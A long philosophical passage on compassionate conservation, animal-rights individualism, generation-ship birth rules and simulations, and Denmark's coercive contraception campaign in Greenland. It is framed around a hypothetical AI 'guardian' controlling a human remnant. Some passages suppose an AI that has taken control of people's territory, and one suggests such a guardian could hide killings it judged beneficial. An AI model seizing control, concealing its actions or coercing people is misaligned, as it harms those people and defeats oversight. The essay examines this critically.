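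The count of deaths is less decisive than it looks, because every small marsupial that escapes a cat will die later, perhaps of hunger or disease. A cull of cats postpones deaths and changes their causes, so a fair comparison depends on how long the spared animals would live and how they would die. Extinction is easier to establish, and the kākāpō is the strongest case for killing predators to prevent it. Some of the islands where the birds found refuge were safe only because people had removed introduced predators. On Whenua Hou, one of the islands where kākāpō now breed, the Department of Conservation poisoned the Pacific rats in 1998. If New Zealanders had refused to kill any rats, cats or stoats, the species would very probably be extinct. Wallach and colleagues nevertheless list New Zealand's plan to eradicate introduced predators by 2050 among their examples of conservation without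 compassion.

Hayward and colleagues also suspect that the principles would forbid too much. Fences stop animals from reaching food or escaping danger, and moving or sterilising animals also harms them, so "do no harm" could rule out the methods that the movement recommends instead of killing. This is a fair objection to an absolute rule, but Wallach and colleagues object only to harm that is both intentional and unnecessary.

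In *The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation* (Just Conservation, 2019), Meera Anna Oommen and colleagues ignore this qualification and attribute to compassionate conservationists the view that nobody should kill an animal for any reason. Their better argument responds to Wallach and colleagues, who had praised India because it restricts hunting and still has nearly all its large carnivores. Oommen and colleagues reply that poor villagers suffer the consequences. Elephants kill several hundred people there each year, and rabies kills about 20,000, while animal protection rules prevent officials from culling stray dogs. The rabies deaths are a weak argument for culling, because vaccinating dogs prevents the disease without killing them. But Oommen and colleagues are right that comfortable people can impose the burdens of compassion for animals on others, and they want the people who live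 beside wildlife to have a say.

Hypothetical cases can remove any doubt about whether killing would work. Suppose the last 200 birds of a species nest on one island, a few rats have swum ashore, poison would certainly kill all the rats, and nothing else would save the birds. A conservationist who accepts the four principles must choose between killing the rats and losing the birds. In *Clarifying compassionate conservation with hypotheticals* (2019), Yasha Rohwer and Emma Marris use hypothetical cases to find out what the movement requires of its followers.

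### Replies and the present state of the debate

Wallach and colleagues admitted in 2018 that some choices are "impossible". They wrote that when no one can protect both the individuals and the species, a compassionate person will endure a sense of responsibility and powerlessness. They described how to feel about the rats and the birds but did not state which should die.

*The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* starts from the same point and concludes that a compassionate conservationist may regularly support harmful policies out of compassion. Conservationists often face tragic situations, in which compassion pulls towards both sides and every option does harm. If the paper is right, compassionate conservation doesn't forbid poisoning the rats. It implies that people should look hard for an alternative first and regret the deaths if they find none, which is close to what many of its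 critics already believe.

In another reply, *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* (2020), Wallach and other supporters take a harder line. They sort the critics' reasons for harming animals into three: that conservation exists to protect biodiversity, that it is already compassionate to animals, and that people should come first. They argue that all three express human exceptionalism, the belief that humans have a moral status separate from and higher than that of every other species.

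This diagnosis doesn't fit the strongest criticism, which weighs the suffering of bandicoots and birds against that of cats and doesn't assume that humans are superior. But it is right that the critics don't apply the same reasoning to people. Hayward and colleagues say that people cause almost all the threats to biodiversity, yet no one in the debate proposes to cull people. Critics who would kill a cat because it kills many other animals need a reason not to treat a destructive human the same way. Most of them presumably think people have rights that cats lack. *Compassionate conservation deserves a morally serious rather than dismissive response* (Coghlan and Cardilini, 2020) accordingly treats the moral status of animals as a central issue in the dispute.

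Alex Callen and other critics of the movement still objected, in *Response to comments on "Compassionate Conservation deserves a morally serious rather than dismissive response"*, that nobody had yet shown how to combine its principles with effective conservation. Middle Island is some evidence against such a broad claim. Coghlan and Cardilini later collected 52 criticisms from 11 articles and examined 33 of them in *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate*. They found that some critics had assumed what they needed to prove, and that the movement allows a wider range of views on values and methods than its opponents suppose. They also left the movement with hard questions, such as whether all sentient animals have equal value and what people should do about suffering in nature.

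The two sides have not converged since. In the encyclopedia entry *Compassionate Conservation*, which cites research from 2024, Ramp and Solomon rename the third principle "promoting equity" and say that the principles were never meant to be fixed. They concede that concern for groups is useful because the threat of extinction moves people to act, but maintain that harming animals in ways nobody would accept for people makes sense only if animals' rights rank below human rights.

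In 2025 and 2026 the same disagreement arose over particular animals, such as the baboons that Nuremberg Zoo killed and the elephants that South African officials want to cull. South Africa requires managers to rule out every other method before culling, a compromise that many people on both sides could accept. But much then depends on who decides that nothing else will work. In the dispute over Madikwe, opponents say that officials neglected contraception.

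### Why a species might matter only through its members

Regan gave the strictest version of the view that only individuals count. In *The Case for Animal Rights* he argued that a species is not an individual and has no rights, and that being one of the last of its kind gives an animal no additional rights. He thought that rescuers who had to choose between the last two members of a rare species and one member of a common species should save the one if death would harm it more than it would harm either of the two. He still opposed destroying the habitats of endangered animals, for the same reason he opposed destroying those of common ones.

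Regan's reason is that each animal has "inherent value". *Three Wrong Leads in a Search for an Environmental Ethic* (Partridge, 1984) explains that he means a value that doesn't depend on anyone's interest in the animal and that makes it disrespectful to treat the animal merely as a means. Rarity depends on how many other animals there are, so it cannot add to this value.

Partridge thinks Regan overlooks what separates people from animals. He holds that rights such as ours belong to persons, beings with self-awareness, reason and an ability to act on principle, and that these abilities depend on language. On this view, a steer doesn't dread slaughter as a condemned prisoner dreads execution. Partridge would give the same rights to a machine or an extraterrestrial that proved to be a person, and he would give infants rights in anticipation of the persons they will become.

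This is a better basis for the ordinary view than species membership, because it rests on a difference that could matter to any guardian, human or not. But it protects people with severe and permanent mental disabilities less well than species membership does. Death can also harm the steer even though it feels no dread, because it loses whatever good life it had ahead.

Two other philosophers explain how someone can care about a species without giving it value apart from its members. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that whatever is good must be good for some creature, and that a species has no point of view from which its survival could be good or bad. But its members' needs matter, including their need for habitats and, often, for others of their kind. Martha Nussbaum holds in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that each animal should have the chance to live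 the kind of life that is characteristic of its species. An elephant's species determines what a good life for it includes, such as company and room to move, but the claim to that life belongs to the individual elephant.

Nussbaum's view makes it harder for the guardian of a human remnant to justify assigning partners by appealing to human nature, because choosing a partner is part of a characteristically human life.

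Singer reaches the same conclusion about species from different premises. He holds that a species is not conscious and so has no interests beyond those of its members, and that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Callicott, in *Solidarity with Animals*, notes that for both Singer and Regan an animal's species is as irrelevant to its moral standing as a person's race or sex. But Singer's theory lets one individual's gains outweigh another's losses, which Regan's generally does not, and this difference matters greatly for culling.

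Gary Varner wrote as an animal liberationist, but he used an argument of this kind to defend what he called therapeutic hunting. Such hunting must be motivated by, and designed to secure, the total welfare of the hunted species, the integrity of its ecosystem, or both. For example, if shooting 40 deer in autumn would prevent 60 from starving in February, fewer deer would die, and if the shots killed quickly, there would be much less suffering. The definition excludes most trophy hunting, since shooting a few impressive males does little to limit births. The argument also gives managers a reason to prefer contraception wherever it would work in time.

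In 1983, before Varner made his case, Regan rejected such reasoning. He thought that reducing total harm cannot justify violating the rights of the deer that hunters shoot, and that wildlife managers should protect animals from people and otherwise leave them alone.

### Jamieson's reconciliation and Callicott's answer

Varner's hunters seem to cross the line Callicott drew in 1980 between animal liberation and environmental ethics, which he treated as opposed. Dale Jamieson denied that the line existed. In *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic* (Jamieson 1997), he observed that the two movements have common enemies, such as people who poison rivers or clear rainforest for cattle, and that animals need somewhere to live. He thought concern for animals alone would justify a good deal of environmental protection.

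Jamieson distinguished primary from derivative value. Beings whose lives can go better or worse from their own point of view have primary value. Mountains, forests and works of art have derivative value, because their importance ultimately depends on how they fit into the lives of such beings. Derivative value can still be very great, and people can value a desert or a painting for its own sake. Jamieson gave the example of Winston Churchill, who moved art out of London during the Second World War using resources that might have saved lives. He thought Churchill might well have been right.

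Callicott (1998), in *'Back Together Again' Again*, agreed with Jamieson's title, though partly "by ironical outcome". If everyone stopped eating meat, farmers would need much less land, and forests and wild animals could return. But almost all the cattle, pigs and chickens would disappear because nobody would breed them, so the movement would eliminate most of the animals it set out to help. An individualist can answer that not breeding a cow doesn't harm any cow. Callicott also pointed out that animals need different things. Deer do well on the new growth after loggers clear a forest, while spotted owls need the old trees, so concern for animals isn't enough to determine how to manage a forest.

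His hardest question was how to determine when derivative value outweighs primary value. Jamieson had left the problem of culling unresolved, and without an answer his theory could permit a great deal. A guardian might say that people cherish humanity for its own sake, as they do a great painting, and that its survival is worth some lives.

Churchill's decision supports only part of this. He may have used lorries and workers that could have saved people, but he didn't kill anyone to make room for the paintings. Similarly, a guardian might spend some of its resources on preserving languages and libraries even though more hospitals would save more lives. The guardian would need a further argument to justify killing someone for the same purpose.

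### What each individualism would allow a guardian to do

Individualism thus covers two different theories. Rights-based individualism, the view of Regan and Korsgaard, forbids using one individual for the benefit of others. Aggregative individualism, the view of Singer, adds up the harms and benefits to everyone and permits harming some individuals when this prevents enough harm to others. Neither gives the species any value beyond that of its members, so neither allows a guardian to sacrifice people for humanity as such. They differ on whether it may sacrifice some people for the sake of others.

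Suppose a guardian looks after 1,000 people and discovers that ten of them carry a gene variant that will kill 40 of their descendants in childhood. Under rights-based individualism, it may tell the ten about the variant, offer them contraception or a way to select healthy embryos, and ask them to use one of these. If they refuse, it must not sterilise them. Under aggregative individualism, it should also start with information and offers, because these do the least harm, but it may use force if those measures fail and the total benefit is large enough.

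The calculation is harder, though, because sterilising the ten would also prevent the births of all their healthy descendants. A utilitarian who counts those lives as a loss may oppose sterilisation, while one who counts only people who will exist either way has to ask what the ten carriers would lose and who would gain.

The difference is clearer in the case of killing. If the remnant had too little food for the winter and killing 50 people would leave enough for 200 others who would otherwise starve, an aggregative guardian would have a reason to kill the 50. Singer's followers can object that a cull would cause terror, that the guardian might be wrong about the harvest, and that a firm rule against killing does more good in the long run. These are strong reasons for human rulers to keep such a rule. They are weaker for an AI that could forecast accurately and hide what it had done, because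 it would make fewer mistakes and cause less fear. The theory therefore protects people least from a very capable and secretive guardian.

Rights-based individualism doesn't depend on those facts, although Regan's version contains an exception. He imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can carry only four, so all will drown unless one goes overboard. He concluded that the dog should go, because it has less to lose by dying. Callicott found it repugnant that anyone should need a theory to choose between a dog and a child. When each individual would lose about as much, Regan thought it better to override the rights of the few than those of the many. A guardian could claim that its people were in a situation like the lifeboat and that the 50 must die.

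Two limits on the exception make this claim hard to sustain. It covers danger to individuals already aboard, so a guardian cannot use it to benefit people who might be born later or to keep the species going. Regan also set the rule aside when violating someone's rights had helped cause the emergency, and a guardian that confined people to one valley without their consent would have caused much of the shortage itself. Korsgaard's theory gives the exception less support. If everything good must be good for someone, then no one receives the combined gains of 200 survivors, and the total does not make up for a death for anyone.

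Only rights-based individualism, then, rules out in principle sacrificing some people to benefit others. But if the ten carriers refuse every offer, their descendants may die young even though force could have prevented it. And if everyone in the remnant freely chose to have no children, a guardian that held this view would have to let humanity end.

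## Birth rules for a human population on a generation ship

The more control a small human population needs to survive, the more an AI guardian would lose by letting people refuse its plans. The most explicit published rules for such control come from planners of generation ships, on which a crew's descendants would complete a voyage to another star. Nobody could join or leave, so the planners have to decide how many people should go, how many children they may have, and with whom.

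Frédéric Marin, an astrophysicist at the University of Strasbourg, wrote a program called HERITAGE to test such rules on simulated crews. In *The HERITAGE project*, Marin lists managing the genetic health of endangered species among the program's possible uses on Earth. The blog post *What is the Magic Number Needed by Humans to Colonize Another Planet* quotes him as saying that it could also calculate a human group's survival rate after a global catastrophe.

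### The rules in HERITAGE

The program HERITAGE (Marin 2017) keeps a separate record for each simulated person. Each year, it removes people who have reached their age of death, along with a few who die unexpectedly. In one chosen year, a disaster also kills 30 per cent of the crew. For each woman of permitted age, the program then picks a man at random, checks that both are fertile and works out how closely they are related. If the relationship is within the limit, the woman may become pregnant. Because every step involves chance, Marin simulated each voyage 100 times.

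Marin began with voyages of 200 years. A crew of 150 living without any limits, with women having three children on average, soon outgrew the ship's 500 places. Marin called this a worst case, because real people would worry about food and avoid incest. He also tried rules proposed by the anthropologist John Moore, under which women had about two children and nobody became a parent before 35 or after 40. A crew of 150 shrank to about 56, and around a fifth of the survivors had parents who were related. A crew of 14,000 under the same rules shrank to 6,171. Two children per woman are too few to maintain a population when some women are infertile and some people die young.

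Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, therefore made the rules respond to the number of people alive. They simulated a voyage to Proxima Centauri b, the nearest known planet outside the solar system, which would take 6,300 years at the top speed of NASA's Parker Solar Probe. Their ship had room for 500 people and four main rules:

- Every year, the program counts the crew and compares the total with 90 per cent of the ship's capacity.
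- Below that line, women may have three children on average. Once the crew reaches it, nobody may conceive until deaths bring the number down again, but women who are already pregnant may give birth.
- Only people aged 32 to 40 may become parents.
- Relatives may not have children together.

Marin and Beluffi made the exception for pregnant women to avoid the social tension that forced abortions would cause. They set the age limits by testing different ranges. When parenthood was allowed only from 35 to 40, the population collapsed even though the program adjusted births every year. Allowing it from 33 to 40 kept the population stable.

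With 25 men and 25 women aboard at the start, 50 per cent (plus or minus 15) of the simulated voyages failed. With 68 people, 94 to 98 per cent succeeded, and with 98 people they all did. Marin and Beluffi concluded that 98 people would be enough for 6,300 years, but called this a lower limit because the program did not yet include genes. The result for 98 people is also uncertain because, even if the true failure rate were 3 per cent, a set of 100 voyages would finish without a failure about one time in twenty.

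Banning relatives from having children together caused many of the failures. With 60 founders, crews that tolerated inbreeding up to the level found in a child of half-siblings, or slightly less, reached the planet without trouble. Under a complete ban, about three voyages in ten died out within the first thousand years, because people ran out of permitted partners while the crew was still small. A guardian that enforced the strictest rule to keep descendants healthy could therefore cause the population to die out.

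Unlike real people, the simulated people also never refuse the partner that the program picks or decide against having children, and a woman may have each child with a different man. Marin and Beluffi acknowledged that a real crew should be larger to allow for sexual preferences, infertility and sudden deaths. They noted that breeders of laboratory animals can halve the number they need by rotating mates in a fixed order, but called such a scheme morally questionable for people.

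### Bigger crews and simulated genes

Later versions relaxed the rules and enlarged the crew. Marin and Beluffi (2020), in *Water and air consumption aboard interstellar arks*, started with 500 people on a ship with room for 1,200 and allowed people to have children between the ages of 18 and 40. The ban on relatives having children together now extended only as far as first cousins once removed. All 100 simulated voyages succeeded, even though three disasters killed 20, 30 and 17 per cent of the crew during the 600-year journey.

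Marin, Beluffi and Fischer (2021), in *Genetic evolution of a multi-generational population in the context of interstellar space*, gave each simulated person a simplified genome with 2,110 positions. They concluded that about 100 founders could keep most of their genetic variety, but a disaster or strong radiation could easily upset this, so a few hundred would be safer. They found a crew of 500 more resilient.

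Part of their evidence for the smaller figure is weak. They started with two variants of a gene, each at 50 per cent, and found that the average frequency over many voyages stayed near 50 per cent for 6,000 years. But chance makes a variant more common on some ships and rarer on others, so the average would stay near 50 per cent even if every ship lost one variant or the other. The relevant measure is how far each ship strays from the average, and the 2021 simulations showed much wider swings in small crews.

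The 2021 version also treated all mutations as harmless. In a second part under the same title, Marin, Beluffi-Marin and Fischer (2025) let gene variants affect lifespan, fertility and miscarriage. At Earth's normal radiation level, a crew of 500 remained genetically stable for 600 years. At about 50 times that level, fertility kept falling, and the researchers expected the population to die out within centuries or a millennium unless the radiation dropped or new genes came in from outside.

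### Why Cameron Smith wants tens of thousands

In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University, recommended a far larger crew of 40,000 as a safe number, including 23,400 people of reproductive age. He assumed a voyage of only about five generations, or 150 years, and allowed for at least one severe catastrophe.

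In a comment on Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), Smith gave some of his reasons. Healthy populations of wild vertebrates almost never fall below about 5,000. The tribal bands of 150 people that others had used as a model were never isolated, because their members married into neighbouring groups. He thought about 18,000 was ideal and roughly doubled it to add a margin of safety, as aircraft engineers do. The point about intermarriage is a good objection to using tribal bands as a model for a sealed ship. The comparison with wild animals is less convincing, since most wild populations have no one to treat their diseases or feed them in a bad year.

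Marin and Beluffi objected that Smith had multiplied statistics together instead of simulating many voyages, but Smith's method accounted for the gradual loss of genetic variety, which their 2018 program ignored. Smith and Marin later co-wrote *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020). *World ships* adds that, genetics aside, a crew on a long voyage must be big enough to keep all the skills it needs.

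### How inbreeding builds up

The two sides disagree mostly because they define a healthy population differently. HERITAGE checks the family tree for close relatives. To calculate a child's inbreeding coefficient, F, it adds up (1/2)^(P + M + 1) for each ancestor the parents share, where P and M are the numbers of generations back to that ancestor from the father and the mother. First cousins share two grandparents, each two generations back, so each grandparent contributes 1/32 and their child's F is 1/16, or 0.0625. F equals the parents' kinship, the probability of shared descent that zoos use to calculate mean kinship.

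In a closed population F tends to rise with every generation. If the effective population size is Ne, the expected value of F after t generations is:

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

An idealised population of Ne people carries 2Ne copies of each gene. Two copies drawn at random from the next generation have a 1/(2Ne) chance of coming from the same parental copy and a 1 − 1/(2Ne) chance of coming from different ones. The probability that two copies share no ancestral copy over the past t generations is therefore (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ, and F is one minus this probability.

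With an effective size of 50, the inbreeding coefficient F is 0.059 after six generations and 0.068 after seven. Everyone is then about as inbred as a child of first cousins. Geneticists usually put such a child's risk of a serious birth defect two or three percentage points above normal. With an effective size of 500, the same level of inbreeding takes about 65 generations. If a generation lasts 30 years, the smaller population reaches it in about 190 years and the larger one in more than 1,900.

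The formula suggests that the crew of 98 would arrive in worse condition than HERITAGE reported. Suppose the ship had an effective size of 200, a rough guess for some 450 people of all ages. If parents were about 36 when their children were born, 6,300 years would span 175 generations, and F would reach about 0.35, higher than the 0.25 of a child born to a brother and sister. The ban on relatives having children together could not prevent this, because everyone aboard would be related through thousands of distant links. The 2018 program must have ignored such links, or it would eventually have forbidden every couple to have children. The harm would probably be smaller than the comparison with siblings implies, since slow inbreeding gives natural selection time to remove some of the worst variants.

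With an effective size of 23,400, Smith's crew would have an inbreeding coefficient (F) of only about 0.0001 after five generations. An effective size of about 40 would keep F below the cousin level for that long, and about 1,600 would do so for 6,300 years. Most of the 40,000 people are therefore there to protect against catastrophe and leave a margin for error. Smith asked an audience at NASA whether they wanted to "just squeak by" or go in good health, according to *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet*.

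According to Centauri Dreams, a crew of 150 in Smith's simulations lost 80 per cent of its genetic diversity in 30 generations. The formula predicts a loss of only about 10 per cent if the effective size is also 150. Smith may have measured diversity differently, for instance by the number of distinct variants, which drops faster because rare ones disappear first. The crew may also have shrunk during the simulated voyage.

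### Equal families or more people

For a population of steady size, biologists often estimate effective size from the spread of family sizes:

Ne ≈ 4N/(2 + V)

N is the number of people who could become parents, including those who end up childless. V is the variance in family size, the average squared difference between each person's number of children and the mean, which is two when the population is steady. If everyone has exactly two children, V is 0 and the effective size is 2N. If children are distributed at random, V is about 2 and the effective size is about N. If 60 per cent of people have no children and the rest have five each, the mean is still two, but V is 6 and the effective size is N/2.

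An effective population size of 500 is a common conservation target for keeping genetic variety over the long term, although some biologists want 1,000. The table shows how many people are needed. The last column assumes that about 58 per cent of people are of reproductive age, as in Smith's plan.

| Family sizes | V | Breeders needed for Ne = 500 | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has two children | 0 | 250 | about 430 |
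| Random variation | 2 | 500 | about 850 |
| 60 per cent have none, 40 per cent have five | 6 | 1,000 | about 1,700 |

A guardian could therefore get the same genetic result by forcing 430 people to have the same number of children or by letting 1,700 people have families of very unequal size. Marin and Beluffi estimated in 2020 that two square kilometres of farmland could support about 1,100 people, so on their figures the larger group would need another 2.3 square kilometres. An AI that controlled the Earth could easily provide even 20 times that much, so saving the land is a weak reason to control how many children every person has.

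The approximation assumes that people with many siblings are no more likely than others to have many children. If they are more likely to, the effective size falls further, and the guardian would need to allow for more people.

A larger population would still face limits. If women had three children on average and nearly all survived, the population would grow by half every generation and eventually fill any space. Carrying capacity would then matter, as it did for Kruger's elephants. But HERITAGE assumes three children per woman whenever there is room, and women in many countries with good contraception now average fewer than two without compulsion. A guardian with plenty of land could wait to see how many children people wanted before deciding whether a limit was necessary.

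A remnant might also start small because a catastrophe had killed nearly everyone else, and growth would then be its best protection. If a population with an effective size of 50 grew by half each generation for six generations, F would reach only about 0.027, compared with 0.059 if it stayed at 50. HERITAGE relies on the same effect, since its crews fill the ship within a few generations and are safest once they have. People would have to want large families for this to work, but nobody would need to tell them whom to have children with.

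Stored sperm and eggs are another way to protect genetic variety without assigning partners. A child of a woman in the remnant and an unrelated donor has an F of zero, however inbred the mother is. Marin noted in 2017 that even a tiny crew could carry enough frozen sperm, eggs or embryos to prevent inbreeding for a very long time, and that using stored sperm is much simpler than fertilising eggs in a laboratory. A guardian could collect cells from willing donors while people were still numerous and offer them to anyone who wanted them. It would have to limit the number of children from each donor, because one donor with hundreds of children would raise V and make many people in the next generation half-siblings.

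Marin thought a mission might not want to depend on such a bank, for technical or social reasons, and Smith would not consider sending a single woman with a sperm bank. Smith wanted people to travel in communities like villages and towns, which have worked for thousands of years. That is a good objection to replacing a community with a sperm bank, but a town could also carry one. If the bank failed, the town would be no worse off than without one, provided it hadn't let its population fall in the meantime.

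The genetic argument for forcing people to have children with particular partners, or to have families of equal size, therefore applies mainly where a guardian keeps the population small and closed. Often the guardian would have chosen this, for example by confining people to one valley, and would have to justify that choice first.

### Whether the first crew can consent for their descendants

Consent before departure could justify a generation ship's rules only for the first crew. On a 6,300-year voyage, nearly everyone who lived under the rules would have been born under them.

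Marin raised the problem in 2017 without settling it. He doubted that a real crew would agree to drastic measures, and he thought the rules should be revised every generation. Letting everyone vote might lead to long delays and incompatible proposals, while leaving the decision to a hierarchy might mean that something like a military government chose the breeding rules. HERITAGE avoids the question because its rules adapt to the number of people aboard and don't depend on what those people want.

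Smith defended raising children on such a voyage by comparing it with the journeys of ancient Polynesians, who took pregnant women across the ocean and had children on distant islands. He added that the ships would be safer for children than the conditions most are born into on Earth. His comparison is a reasonable defence of having children in a risky place, but it doesn't show that parents may bind those children to birth rules as adults. Parents choose a child's home and first language, but people usually think parental authority ends when the child grows up.

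Staying aboard a generation ship would not show that the descendants accept its birth rules. David Hume made a similar point about governments in 1748. He compared the subject of a state to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea, and argued that the man did not consent to the captain's authority by staying. The example applies almost literally to people born on a generation ship, who did not choose to board and could not safely leave.

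Descendants do not have a duty to carry out the founders' plan just because they owe their existence to it. If a couple had a child so that someone would run the family farm, the child could still become a teacher. Others might argue that the descendants have no complaint because they would never have existed without the voyage and its rules, but this shows at most that the founders did not harm them by setting out.

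National constitutions are a better comparison, since they bind people born long after anyone voted for them. Their defenders usually add that later generations can amend them, and rules on a ship could have the same kind of authority if each generation could change them. Even then, a majority vote could justify some rules much more easily than others. A limit on population protects people who share a fixed supply of food, so a person has reason to respect it whether or not her great-grandparents agreed to it. A rule that assigned her a partner would need a different justification, because her neighbours would not go hungry if she chose someone else.

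The limit must also be fair. In Marin and Beluffi's 2018 rules, births stop for everyone when the ship is full. A woman of 39 might lose her last chance to have a child, while a woman of 32 would only have to wait. Later versions allow parenthood from the age of 18, which reduces this unfairness because most people would have many more years to have children. A larger ship would reduce it further.

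The people who design the ship thus make some of the most important decisions about its birth rules. If they launch 98 people in a small ship instead of several thousand in a large one, later generations will have far fewer possible partners and much less freedom over family size. Even if those generations amend the rules, they cannot enlarge the ship. The founders can consent only to the risks they take themselves, so choosing a ship that small would need some other justification.

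If an AI had taken control of the place where a human remnant lived, not even the first generation would have agreed to the birth limits, as a ship's founders do. But the guardian could give the remnant more room, which a crew in mid-voyage cannot get. It could also ask each new generation what limits it would accept, though this would mean little unless the guardian was prepared to change them.

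## Denmark's birth control campaign in Greenland

Planners of generation ships can only guess how people would respond to birth limits they had not chosen, but Greenland provides a historical example. From the mid-1960s, doctors in a Danish birth control programme there fitted thousands of women and girls with contraceptive coils, often without their consent. A coil, or intrauterine device, sits in the womb and can prevent pregnancy for years. Greenland had been a Danish colony until 1953, when it became a county of Denmark, and the Danish state ran its health service until the end of 1991.

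Danish officials wanted to slow the growth of Greenland's population. They weren't trying to preserve Greenlanders as a people, and neither inbreeding nor extinction was a threat, so the campaign is not a test of whether protecting a species could justify controlling births. It is better evidence of how a guardian behaves. Denmark paid for Greenland's hospitals, housing and schools, and its officials believed that smaller families would live better. An AI would be in a similar position if it controlled births in a human remnant, paid for the remnant's needs and thought itself benevolent.

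### Coils, injections and missing consent

The Danish and Greenlandic governments commissioned an independent inquiry, which published its findings on 9 September 2025. Its report, *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 4,070 women had received a coil by the end of 1970, about half of all Greenland-born women of childbearing age. Nobody knows the total for later years.

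The coil reached Greenland in 1964 through a Danish family planning association. Rosen, a senior doctor from the Danish organisation Mothers' Aid, tested it on Greenlandic women in 1966 and 1967. The Population Council, an American organisation concerned about world population growth, donated the coils. Rosen advised doctors to use the largest size where possible, although it could cause more side effects in women who had never given birth.

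The researchers also collected accounts from 354 women. Almost all were between 12 and 37 when they received a coil or a hormone injection, and one was under 12, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of Greenlandic Indigenous women and girls, some as young as 12* (2025). Some had never had sex. *Denmark's apology to Greenlandic women* (Lind Krebs and Andersen, 2025) quotes a woman who was 14 when someone came into her school and told the girls they needed an examination. At the hospital a doctor told her to undress, and the procedure hurt and made her bleed. Greenlandic girls at boarding schools in Denmark had similar experiences.

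Other women learned years later that a doctor had inserted a coil after a birth or an abortion. Aviaq Petersen was 24 when a gynaecologist told her she had one, and she believes it dated from an abortion ten years earlier. Doctors found scarring on her fallopian tubes, and she has never been able to have children, according to the BBC's *Greenland contraception scandal victims hear Danish PM's emotional apology* (2025). Doctors refused some women's requests to remove the coil.

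Lind Krebs and Andersen report that the inquiry could document informed consent in only 47 of the 354 cases. That proportion cannot be applied to all 4,070 women, because the 354 chose to come forward and were mostly recalling events from decades earlier. Many other women may have wanted a coil. The health workers the researchers interviewed rejected or were surprised by the claim that colleagues had acted without consent.

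The evidence about girls is stronger. Until the end of September 1973, the law required a parent's consent before anyone under 18 received contraception. The women described 54 procedures on girls under 18 in Greenland up to 1972, and remembered that they or their parents had consented to only eight. Greenland's chief medical officer had told doctors to get parental consent in writing, but the researchers found none of the forms, which someone may have thrown away.

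Clinic records provide evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Until March 1975, Danish ministries believed that giving contraception to a girl under 15 who had never been pregnant broke the criminal law. Three clinic registers record 17 girls under 15 who had received coils by then, including seven who had never been pregnant.

From the early 1970s some doctors also used Depo-Provera, a hormone injection that prevents pregnancy for about three months. By 1980 its use in Greenland was 30 times as high as in Denmark. Its use also varied greatly between districts, and Jensen and colleagues think this was very probably because of individual doctors' preferences. Sterilisation was outside the inquiry's remit, but the researchers called for a separate investigation of it because a judge had reportedly said in 1964 that doctors in Greenland sterilised people too often and without making sure they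 understood what it meant.

### Why officials wanted fewer births

Better health care and living conditions had led to rapid population growth. Lekvall (2025), in *The Danish 'Coil Campaign' in Greenland*, reports that births peaked at 1,781 in 1966, almost 80 per cent more than 15 years earlier. Between 1960 and 1973 the birth rate fell by nearly two-thirds, from 52.6 to 19.1 per 1,000 inhabitants. Mothers' Aid told the Danish authorities that the coil was probably the main cause. The organisation had an interest in saying so, since its own doctor had run the trial, and other social changes may have contributed. But half the women of childbearing age had a coil, so it must have had a large effect.

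Officials at first worried mainly about poverty in large families and the growing number of very young, unmarried mothers. In 1964 a government committee recommended family planning because it assumed these women's children were more often unwanted. Jensen and colleagues observe that the committee was applying Danish ideas about the family to a society with different customs. The committee didn't consider population growth an economic problem. Its economic adviser thought growth would eventually let Greenland supply its own workers, although it would delay meeting Denmark's targets for housing, schools and health care.

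By the late 1960s officials had lost confidence that Greenland's economy would grow, and they began to treat population size as a problem in itself. More children meant more spending on housing and schools. In the BBC's *Denmark apologises to Greenland's forced contraception victims*, the historian Søren Rud says that slower population growth made it easier to provide housing and welfare, and that colonial attitudes also shaped the policy. Doctors preferred the coil partly because they doubted that Greenlandic women could or would manage other methods, such as the pill.

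A guardian that pays for housing and schools saves money when fewer children are born. It can still sincerely believe that it is limiting births for the families' sake, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason matters more. After births in Greenland fell, interest in contraception disappeared at the highest political levels, although the women still had the coils. This is some evidence that saving money mattered more to the Danish government. The doctors' motives were probably different, since the health service went on promoting contraception, later as a way to prevent abortions.

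The policy was officially voluntary. The authorities provided leaflets in Danish and Greenlandic and said that doctors should offer the coil only after explaining it thoroughly. They also required doctors going to Greenland to train with Rosen, and for several years imposed stricter reporting rules there than in Denmark. But people in Ittoqqortoormiit, a settlement in east Greenland, told ministry officials that doctors were promoting the coil too actively, and the researchers found no sign that anyone responded. Greenland's own elected council had no part in deciding on the campaign, although its chairman received Rosen's report.

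The courts also set a low standard for consent, which a patient could give silently, for instance by lying down on the examination couch. A few women described physical force or threats that the police would fetch them, which were already crimes, but many others seem to have complied because they didn't think they could refuse. Inger Platou, who woke from what she thought was a minor operation and found she had been fitted with a coil, told Jacobsen and Barsoe (2026) that Greenlanders are "very deferential to authority because we are colonial children". People who depended on an AI guardian for food and medicine would probably defer to it in the same way, so it could not treat their silence as consent.

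For years, politicians, doctors and journalists described the campaign as a success because it had lowered the birth rate so quickly. They could tell from the falling birth rate that the coils worked, but not whether the women had agreed to them.

### Apologies, compensation and a truth commission

Naja Lyberth, one of the women, began speaking publicly in 2017, and a Danish podcast revealed the scale of the campaign in 2022. On 27 August 2025, 13 days before the inquiry's report, Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised for "systematic discrimination". Jens-Frederik Nielsen, her counterpart in Greenland, apologised for later cases, dating from 1992 onwards, when Greenland was running its own health service. The BBC reported that a few occurred as late as 2018.

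Frederiksen apologised again in person on 24 September, in Greenland's capital, Nuuk. Elisa Christensen, whom the prime minister named in her speech, told the BBC that the apology was almost like "empty words" without any mention of compensation. A group of 143 women had already sued the Danish state, 138 of whom had been under 18 when they received their coils. On 27 August 2026 the Danish parliament passed a law granting 300,000 kroner, about $46,800, to each affected woman.

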